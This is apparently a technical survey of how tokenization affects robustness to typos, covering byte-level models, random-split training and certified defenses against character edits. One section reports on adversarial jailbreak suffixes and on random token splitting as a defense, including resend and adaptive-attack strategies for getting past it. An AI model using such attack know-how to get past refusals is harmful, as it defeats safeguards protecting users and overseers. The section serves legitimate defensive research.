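All three spell the same word, but the model receives a different input for each. A ten-letter word can be cut in nine places, so it would have 2⁹ = 512 tokenizations if every string of letters were a token. Real vocabularies allow fewer, but the number still grows exponentially with the length of the text.

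### Models that read bytes

Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. An English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character usually takes three. A byte-level model uses these bytes as its tokens, so it doesn't need a tokenizer that might split a misspelled word in an odd place. GPT-4o's tokenizer encodes "doctor" as one token but the misspelling "doctro" as two other tokens. A byte-level model gets the same six bytes for both spellings, with the last two swapped.

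ByT5, published in 2022, is a well-known early example. Its vocabulary has 259 entries, while some multilingual tokenizers have more than 250,000. Altıntaş and colleagues measured how much this design helps by training 14 models that differ only in their tokenizers, one of which is ByT5's. They wrote simple questions that most of the models could answer, altered them, and measured the share of its accuracy that each model lost. "Noise" in this table includes typos, look-alikes, spacing errors and mistakes from scanning printed text:

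| Tokenizer | English noise | Noise in other languages | English spelling and grammar errors | All alterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 (bytes) | 14% | 18% | 4% | 22% |
| TokenMonster | 10% | 18% | 8% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 19% | 8% | 24% |
| Llama 3.2 | 15% | 24% | 11% | 26% |
| Average of all 14 | 15% | 21% | 11% | 24% |

Reading bytes helped with spelling and grammar errors but made almost no difference on English noise. The benchmark has only 40 basic questions per language, each in several altered versions, so gaps of one or two points mean little.

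The most robust tokenizer overall was TokenMonster, which isn't byte-level and has 32,000 tokens derived from English text alone. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that it does well because it limits how many token sequences can represent the same word. For example, many tokenizers have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a space before it, while TokenMonster treats them alike. This is like a much milder form of the shared codes of Jones and colleagues. However, the TokenMonster model was less accurate on unaltered questions.

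The main drawback of reading bytes is that the input becomes longer. In the training text used in *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2026), a token covers 4.73 bytes on average, so a byte-level model has to process almost five times as many symbols. The attention step in most language models compares every symbol with every other, so it needs about 22 times as much computation. A byte-level model also learns from less text in the same number of training steps. Altıntaş and colleagues trained each model on 100 billion tokens, which came to about 100 gigabytes of text for the ByT5 version and 471 for the one with Gemma 2's tokenizer.

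#### Grouping bytes inside the model

Newer designs shorten the sequence by grouping bytes inside the network. The Byte Latent Transformer, published in 2025, forms groups according to how hard the next byte is to predict, so that unpredictable passages get more computation. H-Net learns where to put the boundaries:

1. An encoder reads the bytes and gives each one a vector that reflects its context.
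2. A routing module compares each vector with the one before it and starts a new chunk where they differ enough.
3. The main network, which does most of the work, processes one vector per chunk.
4. A decoder spreads the results back over the bytes and predicts the next byte.

For step 2, the module transforms the two vectors and computes their cosine similarity s, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The probability of a boundary is

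p = (1 − s) / 2,

and a new chunk begins if p is above one half, which means that s is negative.

A typo can still move a chunk boundary. But H-Net computes each chunk's vector from its bytes instead of looking it up in a table, so an unusual chunk can get a vector close to a familiar chunk's.

Dang and colleagues changed how H-Net learns to form chunks. Their version starts with a target of about five bytes per chunk and raises it to 6.5 as training proceeds. They compared it with the original H-Net and a Llama 3.2 model, all trained on the same English web text. The test was HellaSwag, which asks for the most natural continuation of a passage from four options, so guessing scores 25%:

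| Alteration | Llama 3.2, 1.5B | H-Net, 1.3B | H-Net with growing chunks, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 55.0% | 54.9% |
| Characters deleted | 26.6% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| Characters repeated | 26.9% | 29.0% | 29.9% |
| Spaces added | 29.7% | 31.2% | 31.3% |
| Random capitals | 25.7% | 26.9% | 28.3% |
| All capitals | 29.6% | 38.8% | 39.7% |

The byte-level models scored higher in every row, but this is weak evidence of robustness to typos. The text was so heavily damaged that most scores are close to chance, and the H-Net models were about six points ahead on clean text. With deleted characters, their lead was only about two points. The clear exception is text in capitals. A tokenizer can give "HOUSE" and "house" unrelated tokens, while the byte for a capital letter always differs from the lowercase byte by the same amount. A test with one or two typos per passage would be more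 informative.

#### Chosen edits against models that read characters

Those tests used fixed kinds of damage, but edits chosen by an attacker have been much more harmful to models that read characters. In experiments by Pruthi and colleagues, one chosen edit per review flipped 54% of a character-level classifier's correct answers, but only 26% of a word-level classifier's. The word-level classifier replaces most misspellings with the same placeholder.

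Character-level and subword models both receive a different input for each misspelling, so switching from subwords to bytes doesn't limit which misspellings an attacker can use. The switch can help only if it makes the model treat misspellings more like the original word.

Character-level models also make it easier to search for damaging edits, because attacks such as HotFlip can use the model's gradient for every letter. The classifiers in these experiments are small and old, so the results are weak evidence of how H-Net would do. But neither Altıntaş and colleagues nor Dang and colleagues tested their models against edits chosen to cause errors.

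### Training on random splits

A model can keep its tokenizer and still learn how words are built from smaller pieces. During training, a program splits some words differently each time they appear, without changing any letters. When the model is in use, the tokenizer works normally, so the method adds no delay.

#### BPE-dropout

Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita (2019), in *BPE-Dropout*, introduced a simple way to do this with byte-pair encoding. A normal BPE tokenizer splits a word into letters and then applies the merges it has learned, in order of priority, until none is left. BPE-dropout randomly blocks some of them:

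1. Split the word into letters.
2. List all the merges that are possible now.
3. Remove each one from the list with probability p.
4. Apply the remaining merge with the highest priority and return to step 2. If the list is empty, stop.

With p = 0, this is the normal tokenizer, and with p = 1, every word stays split into letters. Provilkov and colleagues mostly used p = 0.1.

At that rate, the process rarely stops early. The chance of removing every possible merge is 0.1³, or one in a thousand, when there are three, and one in ten when only one is left. Words therefore usually end up whole or in a few large pieces. Removing a merge can also allow a different one to happen first, which produces unusual pieces, such as "relat" and "ed" in "unrelated".

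The number of extra splits rises steeply with p. When Steger and colleagues applied BPE-dropout to a 15-word sentence with Llama 3's tokenizer, it produced an average of 0.75 extra splits at p = 0.1, 3.0 at p = 0.25 and 22.4 at p = 0.5.

Provilkov and colleagues tested whether this training helps with typos, although the model never saw any in training. They gave each word in a translation test a 10% chance of one random deletion, insertion or substitution. The table gives BLEU scores:

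| Translation | Clean text, normal → dropout | Text with typos, normal → dropout | Loss from typos, normal → dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 27.4 → 28.0 | 24.5 → 26.0 | 3.0 → 2.0 |
| German to English | 32.7 → 34.2 | 29.7 → 32.0 | 3.0 → 2.2 |
| English to French, 4 million sentences | 33.4 → 33.9 | 30.3 → 32.1 | 3.1 → 1.7 |
| English to French, 16 million sentences | 34.4 → 34.8 | 31.2 → 32.9 | 3.1 → 1.9 |

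Dropout improved translations of clean text a little and reduced the loss from typos by 28% to 44%, probably because the model learned more about word fragments. A normal tokenizer almost always merges a common fragment into a longer token, so the model sees few examples of the fragment on its own, but a typo can make it appear that way. After training with dropout, tokens with similar vectors also had more letter sequences in common.

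BPE-dropout sometimes hurts performance on clean text. *Nested Byte-Level Vocabularies Are Cheap to Deploy and Expensive to Share* (2026) found that it made a model 1.40% worse on normally tokenized text. But the model did better than a normally trained one when the tokenizer could use only 2,048 tokens, which forces it to cut words into smaller pieces. It needed 1.93 bits to predict each byte of text, compared with 2.37 for the normally trained model.

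When an existing model is trained further with BPE-dropout, which splits tokens randomly, the dropout rate matters. *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024) tried rates up to 0.8 and found that moderate ones helped, while high ones produced fragments that conflicted with what the model had learned before. According to *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024), developers of large models don't commonly use BPE-dropout because random tokenization slows down training.

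#### StochasTok

Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *StochasTok*, avoid most of this extra work by splitting tokens after the normal tokenizer has finished:

1. Tokenize the text normally.
2. Pick a token at random.
3. If two shorter tokens in the vocabulary spell the same string, replace the token with such a pair, chosen at random. Otherwise leave it alone.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the number of attempts reaches a set fraction of the text's original length in tokens, by default one tenth.

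StochasTok might split "example" into "exam" and "ple", then split "exam" again. It uses only tokens already in the model's vocabulary, whereas BPE-dropout can produce fragments that aren't. A developer can therefore add StochasTok to a finished model with a little more training. An extra 2,000 training steps were enough for a small model with 50 million parameters to learn to answer questions about spelling, such as which of four words contains the most "n"s.

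Sims and colleagues found no loss on standard benchmarks with their small model, but Steger and colleagues found a loss when they trained the same kind of model from scratch with five times as many splits. Accuracy fell from 37.8% to 33.0% on school science questions and from 31.6% to 29.6% on HellaSwag. This model had also learned to write unusual splits, which makes normally tokenized answers less probable. Steger and colleagues point out that later training can avoid this by splitting only the question.

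StochasTok can't produce every possible split. It can't split "revolution" into "re", "vol" and "ution", even if all three are tokens, because it would first have to create "revol" or "volution", and neither is in the vocabulary. It also produces some splits more often than others. Steger and colleagues therefore designed Uniform-K, which fixes the number of extra splits in the whole text and gives every tokenization with that many extra splits the same probability.

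### How well the training protects against other splits

Steger and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-1b, a model with about a billion parameters, on questions about the letters in words. They then tested it on normally tokenized questions and on random tokenizations of the same questions:

| Splits in fine-tuning | Extra splits per token in fine-tuning | Normal tokens | Random tokenization |
|---|---|---|---|
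| None | 0 | 94.0% | 64.2% |
| StochasTok | 0.1 | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| StochasTok | 0.5 | 94.8% | 94.3% |
| Uniform-K | 0.1 | 93.8% | 89.0% |
| Uniform-K | 0.5 | 96.2% | 95.6% |

The normally trained model lost 29.8 points even though the letters had not changed. Fine-tuning with one extra split for every two tokens removed nearly all of this loss without lowering accuracy on normal tokens.

They also searched for the most harmful tokenization. The attack starts from the canonical tokenization, tries all similar ones, moves to the one that most favours a wrong answer, and repeats. This cut the normally trained model's accuracy from 94% to 6.1%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. After fine-tuning with Uniform-K, accuracy under attack was 69.6%. Both figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, because the search can miss worse tokenizations. In further tests, the methods that can produce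 more kinds of splits had a larger advantage when the search started from a random tokenization or could make larger changes.

This attack is less of a threat to a typical chatbot than you might expect from the numbers, because someone who sends text can't choose how the service tokenizes it. An attacker would need to send tokens directly or run the model themselves.

#### Examples in the prompt

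When retraining isn't possible, a user can put solved examples with unusual token splits in the prompt. Steger and colleagues tried this with Llama-8b and ten examples. When the examples had normal tokens, random tokenization of the question lowered accuracy on the letter questions from 83.9% to 70.3%. When StochasTok had split the examples, the drop was less than half as large, from 87.7% to 81.8%. The benefit was small on other tasks. On HellaSwag, accuracy on randomly tokenized questions rose from 50.2% to 50.9%.

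Split examples also helped against the search for the worst tokenization. Accuracy on the letter questions fell from 83.8% to 18.8% with five normally tokenized examples, and from 89.2% to 50.4% with five split examples.

### Does robustness to other splits help with typos?

A model that handles unusual splits may still fail on typos. Training on random splits may show the model "doct" followed by "or", which helps it recognize "doct" as the beginning of "doctor". But it never shows the model "doct" followed by "ro" as a misspelling of that word, so the model still has to work out that two letters are in the wrong order.

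The translation results of Provilkov and colleagues are the best evidence that training on randomly split tokens helps defend against character-level attacks, but they cover only random typos, and the models are from 2019.

Steger and colleagues tested the link more directly by running their 50-million-parameter model on the benchmark of Altıntaş and colleagues. With normal tokenization at test time, training on StochasTok splits raised accuracy on questions with keyboard slips from 29.3% (12 of 41) to 41.5% (17 of 41), a difference small enough that chance could explain much of the gain. Accuracy fell from 58.5% to 41.5% on questions with contractions, and from 37.5% to 36.2% over the whole benchmark.

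Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, compared the effects of typos and random token splits on OLMo-2-7B, which had not been deliberately trained on either. The model solved more short Python programming tasks when the descriptions contained keyboard typos than when they were randomly split. Random splitting often breaks a word into many small pieces, and the randomly split prompts had more tokens than those with typos. The comparison therefore shows that heavy splitting can do more damage than a typo, but not how much of a typo's damage comes from the change in how the word is split.

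The way typos fragment words is probably only part of the problem. In Zhu and colleagues' mathematics test, swapped letters fragmented words just as much as keyboard slips but did less harm. None of these studies tested whether training on random splits helps against typos that an attacker has chosen.

### Splitting tokens at random to stop jailbreaks

Random splitting can also defend a model while it is in use. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) uses it against adversarial suffixes, the machine-optimized strings that jailbreak a chatbot. The defense runs BPE-dropout on every incoming prompt, which leaves the text unchanged but gives the model different and usually more tokens.

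They expected this to work because a suffix probably depends on a particular combination of tokens. Splitting "studying" into "study" and "ing" should hardly affect an ordinary request, since language models' training data contains many misspelled and broken words. But splitting a token in the suffix could break the combination that the attacker's program found.

The suffixes had 20 tokens, and the program had optimized them against Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested these two models and Falcon-7B, with dropout rates of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A rate of 0.4 worked best for Vicuna and Guanaco. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered:

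| Model | Without a suffix, normal → split | With a suffix, normal → split |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 6% → 11% | 79% → 52% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31% → 33% | 95% → 52% |
| Falcon-7B | 78% → 73% | 70% → 78% |

The defense helped Vicuna and Guanaco, but both still answered about half of the harmful requests that had a suffix attached. Falcon answered most harmful requests even without a suffix, so the defense had few refusals to preserve.

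Splitting also made Vicuna answer more harmful requests that had no suffix. At higher dropout rates, Guanaco answered about as many requests without a suffix as with one. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that these models had learned to refuse normally tokenized requests but were worse at refusing the same requests in unusual tokens. They suggest using BPE-dropout during fine-tuning so that models refuse these requests too. Steger and colleagues' results make this plausible, but their tests used multiple-choice questions and didn't measure refusals.

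Because the split is random, an attacker can resend the same prompt and get a different tokenization. If each attempt independently had a 52% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 89% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because some requests will fail however often the attacker repeats them.

#### Cost and adaptive attacks

Random splitting made answers to ordinary prompts worse. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model, a dropout rate of 0.4 lowered Vicuna's score from 54.4% to 47.6% and Guanaco's from 53.2% to 48.9%. Splitting also makes token sequences longer, which uses up more of the model's limited input length.

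An attacker who knows about the defense could try a suffix that is hard to split further. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues built suffixes from single characters separated by spaces. With the defense on, these succeeded on 11% of requests to Vicuna and 50% to Guanaco, no better than the original suffixes. But they were weak even with the defense off, succeeding on only 7% of requests to Vicuna, and the program had optimized them against the undefended models. A stronger test would look for a suffix that works on average over many random splits.

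Paraphrasing gave better protection in the same study. Having ChatGPT reword each prompt reduced the attack success rate from 79% to 5% for Vicuna and from 96% to 33% for Guanaco, about the same as without a suffix. It lowered AlpacaEval scores by around 10 to 15%, about as much as random splitting or slightly more. But paraphrasing needs a second model, and an attacker with full access to that model can search for a prompt that makes it output the suffix. Other defenses change random characters in the prompt, which alters the spelling as well as the tokens.

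### As models learn to ignore the split

Language models gradually learn to read unusual splits without special training. Jain, Day and Can call this partial indifference retokenization symmetry. They measured it in OLMo-2-7B at different points in its training by giving the model normal and unusual tokenizations of the same programming task. For each layer, they took the vector h that the network computed at the end of the prompt and calculated the difference

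x = h(unusual tokenization) − h(canonical tokenization).

If the model completely ignored the split, x would be zero. Both the average difference and its variation between tokenizations shrank during training in every examined layer except the last. The pattern was similar for typos, so the model was also learning to treat a misspelled prompt more like the correct one.

The model's answers showed the same trend. As training went on, it solved more programming tasks with both normal tokens and unusual splits. Both rates rose sharply when it learned to follow instructions, though it always did better with normal tokens. Stronger models from other families also tended to do better on unusual splits, so this skill seems to improve with general ability.

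Other normally trained models also handle unusual token splits fairly well. When *Broken Tokens?* (2025) split Chinese questions into single characters, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 77.8% to 74.2% on general knowledge and from 78.8% to 76.8% on mathematics. In Steger and colleagues' tests, random tokenization lowered Llama-8b's accuracy by 1.9 points on questions about everyday physical tasks, compared with 13.6 points on the letter questions. The large losses thus come mainly from questions about spelling, or from fine-tuning on a narrow set of normally tokenized questions.

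This trend both helps and hurts random splitting as a jailbreak defense. If a model ignored the split completely, the defense would not lower the quality of ordinary answers, but it would not stop adversarial suffixes either, because a suffix would have the same effect however it was split. Real models ignore the split only partly. Jain, Day and Can measured the symmetry on meaningful text, and a gibberish suffix may still depend on its exact tokens. The 2023 success rates therefore can't be applied to current models without new tests.

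## Guarantees for a bounded number of edits

A certificate is a proof that no string within k edits of a given text changes the classifier's prediction. The largest k for which the proof works is the text's certified radius. The proof holds even against an adaptive attacker with unlimited computing power, because it covers every string within k edits.

A certificate doesn't show that the prediction is right, and it can cover edits that change the correct label. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "He likes cat", which is one word away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". If a sentiment classifier's prediction for "He likes cat" is certified against one changed word, the classifier must give the other two sentences the same label, so it is wrong about one of them.

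Some certificates are calculated from the model's weights and hold with certainty. Others are based on random samples and hold only with high probability, usually 95%. Out of 1,000 certificates of the second kind, up to 50 could be false on average, though the real number is probably lower because the proofs are conservative.

An evaluator can find out for certain whether any single edit changes a classifier's prediction by running the classifier on every variant of the text. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* did this with small classifiers that read single characters. A news article had up to 85,686 variants, and checking them took 29 seconds per article with one of the models. Two edits took too long to check. The shared codes of Jones and colleagues also give an exact answer, but only for typos that don't change each word's first or last letter.

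### Passing ranges through the network

Interval bound propagation replaces each number inside a network with a range that covers every permitted input. Suppose one unit computes 2a − b + 1, where a lies between 0 and 1 and b between 1 and 2. Its lowest value is 0 − 2 + 1 = −1 and its highest is 2 − 1 + 1 = 2. In general, if a layer has weights W and offset c, and its inputs lie between l and u, then

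lowest output = W⁺l + W⁻u + c

highest output = W⁺u + W⁻l + c

where W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. The next step in many networks, called ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero, so the range from −1 to 2 becomes 0 to 2. The calculation continues to the last layer. If the lowest possible score of the predicted label is still above the highest possible score of every other label, no permitted edit can change the prediction.

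The ranges become too wide as they pass through the layers, because the method doesn't track how numbers depend on each other. Suppose two units both output the same number x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the method lets each output vary separately between 0 and 1, so it gives a range from −1 to 1. Later layers start from these overly wide ranges and can widen them further.

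Substitutions fit this scheme because they don't change the text's length, so each position has its own range. An insertion or deletion changes the length and shifts every later letter, which a fixed set of ranges can't represent.

Even if an attacker can only substitute one letter, the range at every position has to include the whole alphabet, because the attacker could change any letter to any other. Together, the ranges cover every text of that length, and a useful classifier can't give all of those texts the same label.

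Po-Sen Huang and colleagues avoided this problem in 2019 by starting the ranges later in the network. Their classifier has a convolutional layer, which scans short windows of neighbouring characters, followed by a pooling layer, which combines the results into a fixed number of features. The method runs every one-edit variant through these layers and records the lowest and highest value of each feature. It then widens these ranges to cover more edits and passes them through the rest of the network. Because the attacker could only replace a character with one on a neighbouring key, there were at most 206 one-edit variants of a film review and 722 of a news article.

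*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* adapted this method to insertions and deletions, which is possible because pooling gives the same number of features for a text of any length. But stretching the ranges is no longer valid, so the adapted method covers only one edit. It also takes about as long as running the classifier on every variant, which would give the exact answer instead of a bound.

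### Limiting the effect of each edit

The same study introduced LipsLev, which calculates how much a single edit can change the classifier's scores, then checks how many such changes can add up without changing the prediction. It does this without examining variants.

For a text S, let the margin g(S) be the score of the predicted label minus the score of another label. The prediction stays the same as long as this margin is positive for every other label. A number G is a Lipschitz constant of the margin if, for any two texts,

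|g(S) − g(S′)| ≤ G × d(S, S′)

where d is the Levenshtein distance. Each edit can then lower the margin by at most G, so the certified radius is

k = ⌊g(S) / G⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With several other labels, the smallest result counts. If the margin is 2.7 and G is 1, two edits leave a margin of at least 0.7, but three could bring it to −0.3. The text therefore has a certified radius of 2.

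#### From one layer to the next

To find G, LipsLev finds a constant for each layer and multiplies them. This takes a distance that works between layers, where the text has become a sequence of vectors and Levenshtein distance no longer applies. LipsLev uses the ERP distance, which charges for edits according to their size. Inserting or deleting a vector costs its length, and replacing one vector with another costs the distance between them. If A and B are two sequences that begin with the vectors a and b, and A⁻ and B⁻ are the same sequences without those vectors, then

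D(A, B) = min{ ‖a‖ + D(A⁻, B), ‖b‖ + D(A, B⁻), ‖a − b‖ + D(A⁻, B⁻) }

When one sequence is empty, the distance is the sum of the norms of the vectors in the other. For a suitable choice of the norm ‖ ‖, the distance equals the Levenshtein distance on the original characters.

The constants for the classifier are:

- **Character vectors:** the length of the longest vector or the largest distance between two of them, whichever is greater. One edit can't change the sequence by more than this.
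- **Each convolutional layer:** the sum of the sizes of its weight matrices, one for each position in the window. The sum is necessary because one character appears in several overlapping windows.
- **ReLU and the sum over all positions:** 1, because neither step increases distances.
- **The last layer:** the size of the difference between the two labels' weight vectors.

If the first, second and last constants are 2, 3 and 0.5, then G = 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3. A margin of 2.7 would be too small to certify even one edit.

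Ordinary training produces much larger constants. A normally trained model classified 87.2% of film reviews (SST-2) correctly, but its G was 129 and the method certified none of them. LipsLev therefore divides each layer's output by its constant during training, which keeps G at or below 1. This lowered clean accuracy to 66.6% and let the method certify 7.2% of the reviews against one edit. Penalizing a large G during training worked no better. The method certified almost no reviews when the penalty was mild, and a strong penalty produced models that gave nearly every review the same label.

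#### Results

This table shows the accuracy of LipsLev models on four test sets. The researchers tried three ways of measuring vector length, and each row shows the one that gave LipsLev the highest certified accuracy under one edit. The exact figures come from trying every edit:

| Test set | Clean accuracy | Exact robust accuracy, one edit | Certified by intervals, one edit | Certified by LipsLev, one edit | Certified by LipsLev, two edits |
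|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.8% | 62.1% | 29.1% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 69.7% | 45.2% | 19.0% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
| IMDB (longer film reviews) | 74.6% | 67.4% | 61.5% | 31.4% | 5.9% |
| Fake-News (50 articles) | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 91.3% | 75.3% |

The film review results are very weak. A classifier that always gave the more common label would be right on about 56% of the SST-2 reviews under any attack, three times LipsLev's certified accuracy under one edit. On AG-News, always choosing the same one of the four topics would score about 25%. LipsLev beats that under one edit but not under two.

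Much of the weakness in these guarantees comes from the proof method rather than the models. On AG-News, the model withstood every possible one-character edit on 62.1% of the articles, but LipsLev could prove this for only 38.8%. The Charmer attack came very close to the true figure, leaving 62.2% accuracy under one edit. Under two edits, Charmer left 46.5% accuracy and LipsLev could prove 13.9%, so the true robust accuracy lies between those figures.

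Long texts are easier to certify. On a larger sample of 1,000 fake-news articles, LipsLev certified 88.9% under one edit, 76.0% under two and 4.3% under ten. The classifier sums evidence from all positions, so a long article can have a large margin, while the effect of one edit stays limited.

LipsLev needs only one run of the classifier per text, which takes about a hundredth of a second for a news article. The study describes it as four to seven orders of magnitude faster than the alternatives, but its own timings show it is about 900 to 165,000 times faster, or three to five orders of magnitude.

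#### Why LipsLev doesn't cover transformers

LipsLev works only for convolutional classifiers, and adding more convolutional layers lowered both clean and certified accuracy. Almost all current language models are transformers, whose attention step has no finite Lipschitz constant, so there is no fixed limit on how much a small change in the input can alter the output. Most transformers also use a tokenizer, and one changed letter can replace a token with several others, so LipsLev would need a limit on that effect too. Removing the tokenizer isn't an easy solution, because transformers tend to do poorly on classification tasks when they read single characters.

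### Deleting parts of the text and voting

Randomized smoothing avoids these obstacles by treating the classifier as a black box. It classifies many randomly changed copies of a text and returns the most common label. The proof depends only on how the copies are made and how many votes each label gets, so the classifier can have any design.

RS-Del makes the copies by deleting parts of the input at random:

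1. Delete each unit of the text, such as a character or a word, with a fixed probability p, independently of the others.
2. Classify what is left.
3. Repeat this for 1,000 copies and choose the most common label.
4. Classify another 4,000 copies, and use them to calculate a lower limit μ on the probability that a random copy gets this label. The limit holds with 95% confidence.
5. Calculate the certified radius from μ and p.

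Smoothing usually works badly with a classifier trained only on intact texts, so the classifier is also trained on texts shortened by random deletions.

#### Where the guarantee comes from

When an attacker substitutes r units, deleting the same positions from the original and the altered text removes all r altered positions with probability pʳ. The two shortened texts are then identical and get the same label.

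With probability 1 − pʳ, at least one altered unit survives. In the worst case, every such copy of the original had the predicted label and every such copy of the altered text loses it. The predicted label's probability therefore falls by at most 1 − pʳ:

score on the altered text ≥ μ − 1 + pʳ

With two possible labels, the prediction is safe while this is above one half, so the certified radius is

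r = ⌊log(1.5 − μ) / log p⌋

This agrees with Huang and colleagues' theorem for Levenshtein distance. For μ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, it gives log 0.55 / log 0.9 ≈ 5.67, which rounds down to 5 edits. After five edits the score is at least 0.95 − 1 + 0.59 = 0.54, while after six the guaranteed minimum is only 0.48.

Random deletion also protects against insertions and deletions. If the attacker inserts a unit, the copies match once random deletion removes it from the altered text. If the attacker deletes a unit, they match once random deletion removes it from the original. Substitutions are the worst case for the proof because random deletion has to remove both the original unit and its replacement, each from its own text. If the attacker can only insert and delete, the radius in the example rises from 5 to 6.

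#### The limit set by the deletion rate

Even if every copy gets the same label, μ can't exceed 1, so the radius can't exceed log 0.5 / log p. The only way to raise this ceiling is to delete more. Huang and colleagues tested the method on malware detection, where the units are the bytes of a program:

| Share deleted | Highest possible radius | Median certified radius | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
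| None | – | – | 98.9% |
| 90% | 6 | 6 | 97.1% |
| 95% | 13 | 13 | 97.8% |
| 99% | 68 | 68 | 98.1% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 137 | 96.5% |
| 99.9% | 692 | 688 | 83.7% |

The median is at or near the ceiling in every row, so the classifier's votes were almost unanimous for at least half of the files. Most texts are too short to reach such radii. The programs were typically around 250,000 bytes long, so a typical program still had more than a thousand bytes after losing 99.5% of them, while a film review of 100 characters would usually have none left at that rate.

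RS-Del can also protect one label more than the other. An attacker wants a filter to accept spam, and has little reason to make it reject an ordinary email. The filter could therefore flag an email as spam when 20% of the copies look like spam, instead of half. In the earlier example, this would raise the radius for spam from 5 edits to 13. A lower threshold can cause more false alarms, but in the malware tests it raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes without lowering accuracy.

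### Random deletion on text

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, applied random deletion to text and extended the proof to tasks with more than two labels. Let μ be the lower limit on the winning label's probability and μ′ an upper limit on the runner-up's. After r edits, the winner can lose at most 1 − pʳ and the runner-up can gain at most 1 − pʳ, which gives

r = ⌊log(1 − (μ − μ′)/2) / log p⌋

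If the model gives 70% of the copies the winning label and 10% the runner-up label, and p is 0.9, the radius is 3. With two labels, μ′ is 1 − μ, so the formula is the same as before.

They used RoBERTa, a transformer closely related to BERT, and deleted whole words. The radii in this table therefore count words:

| Test set | Average words | Clean accuracy, plain RoBERTa | Clean accuracy, 90% deleted | Median radius, 90% deleted | Clean accuracy, 99% deleted | Median radius, 99% deleted |
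|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 38 | 94.8% | 91.7% | 3 | 25.1% | 0 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 | 68.0% | 6 |
| Spam-assassin (spam) | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 | 84.2% | 25 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 | 86.9% | 19 |
| SatNews (satirical news) | 385 | 94.2% | 93.2% | 5 | 85.8% | 16 |

A classifier can do surprisingly well on a tenth of the words. Spam detection lost almost no accuracy, probably because spam contains many telltale words and a few usually survive. Accuracy fell more on film reviews, which also had the smallest radius even though they are as long as the spam emails. Their sentiment can depend on one adjective or a "not". At a 99% deletion rate, most copies of a short AG-News item contain no words, so the classifier has nothing to base a prediction on.

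The method also helped against an attack that exceeded the certified radius. Under DeepWordBug, the typo attack from the phishing tests, plain RoBERTa's accuracy was 30.0% on film reviews and 61.4% on satirical news. With 90% deletion, it was 49.9% and 81.8%. DeepWordBug is an older attack, so these figures may overstate the method's robustness.

#### Edits to words, tokens and letters

The unit of deletion determines what a radius means for typos. CERT-ED's tests split the text at spaces, so replacing "doctor" with either "doctro" or "dxxtrq" counts as one edit. A radius of 3 covers any number of typos within any three words. It also covers replacing those words with unrelated ones, which is much more protection than typos require and partly explains why the radii are small.

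Changes to spaces use up more edits. Turning "charming" into "ch arming" counts as two because it replaces one word and adds another. Deleting the space between two words also counts as two.

A radius that counts subword tokens would be harder to interpret. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, changing "doctor" to "doctro" takes two token edits, and a single typo that splits a word into more pieces might exceed a radius of 3 tokens.

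Randomly deleting single characters would give a radius that counts letters directly, but a text with 90% of its letters missing is much harder to understand than one with 90% of its words missing. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* tested random character deletion with its own classifiers. On AG-News, clean accuracy fell from 74.8% to 48.2%, and only 4.6% of articles had a correct label certified under one edit. On film reviews, random deletion certified 22.4% under one edit, compared with 14.6% for LipsLev on the same model. The test was unfair to random deletion because the classifiers had been trained for LipsLev instead of on text with missing letters.

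#### Why other random changes cover less

RanMASK, an earlier method, replaces random words with a placeholder instead of deleting them. This preserves the text's length, so the guarantee covers only substituted words. RanMASK did better on short news items, where the positions of the remaining words are informative. CERT-ED was more accurate on the four sets of longer texts. It also certified a text in between a quarter and three fifths of the time RanMASK took, because its copies are shorter.

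Another method, Text-CRS, has separate certificates for inserted and deleted words, which hold only if the total distance the words move stays within a limit. But deleting the first word moves every later word forward, and this alone exceeds the limit if the text has more than two words. Huang and colleagues conclude that these certificates don't cover even one arbitrary insertion or deletion in such texts. A guarantee for insertions is therefore of little use unless it specifies where the attacker can insert.

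#### Deleting more from longer texts

A fixed deletion rate is a compromise if texts vary in length. A rate of 99% leaves about four words of a 400-word article but usually none of a 40-word one. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, make the rate depend on the number of units n in the text:

p(n) = max(p₀, 1 − k/n)

Here p₀ is the minimum deletion rate and k is roughly the number of units to keep. With p₀ = 0.9 and k = 20, the method deletes 90% of a 200-word text, 95% of a 400-word text and 98% of a 1,000-word text, leaving about 20 words in each case.

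Varying the deletion rate with text length makes the proof harder, because an attacker who inserts a word also changes the rate, and with it the chance that each unaltered word survives. AdaptDel therefore calculates how far the score could fall for the worst possible classifier that fits the observed votes. Because the rate depends only on length, the method can check each combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions without listing the altered texts. A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and uses the training data to find a good rate for each group.

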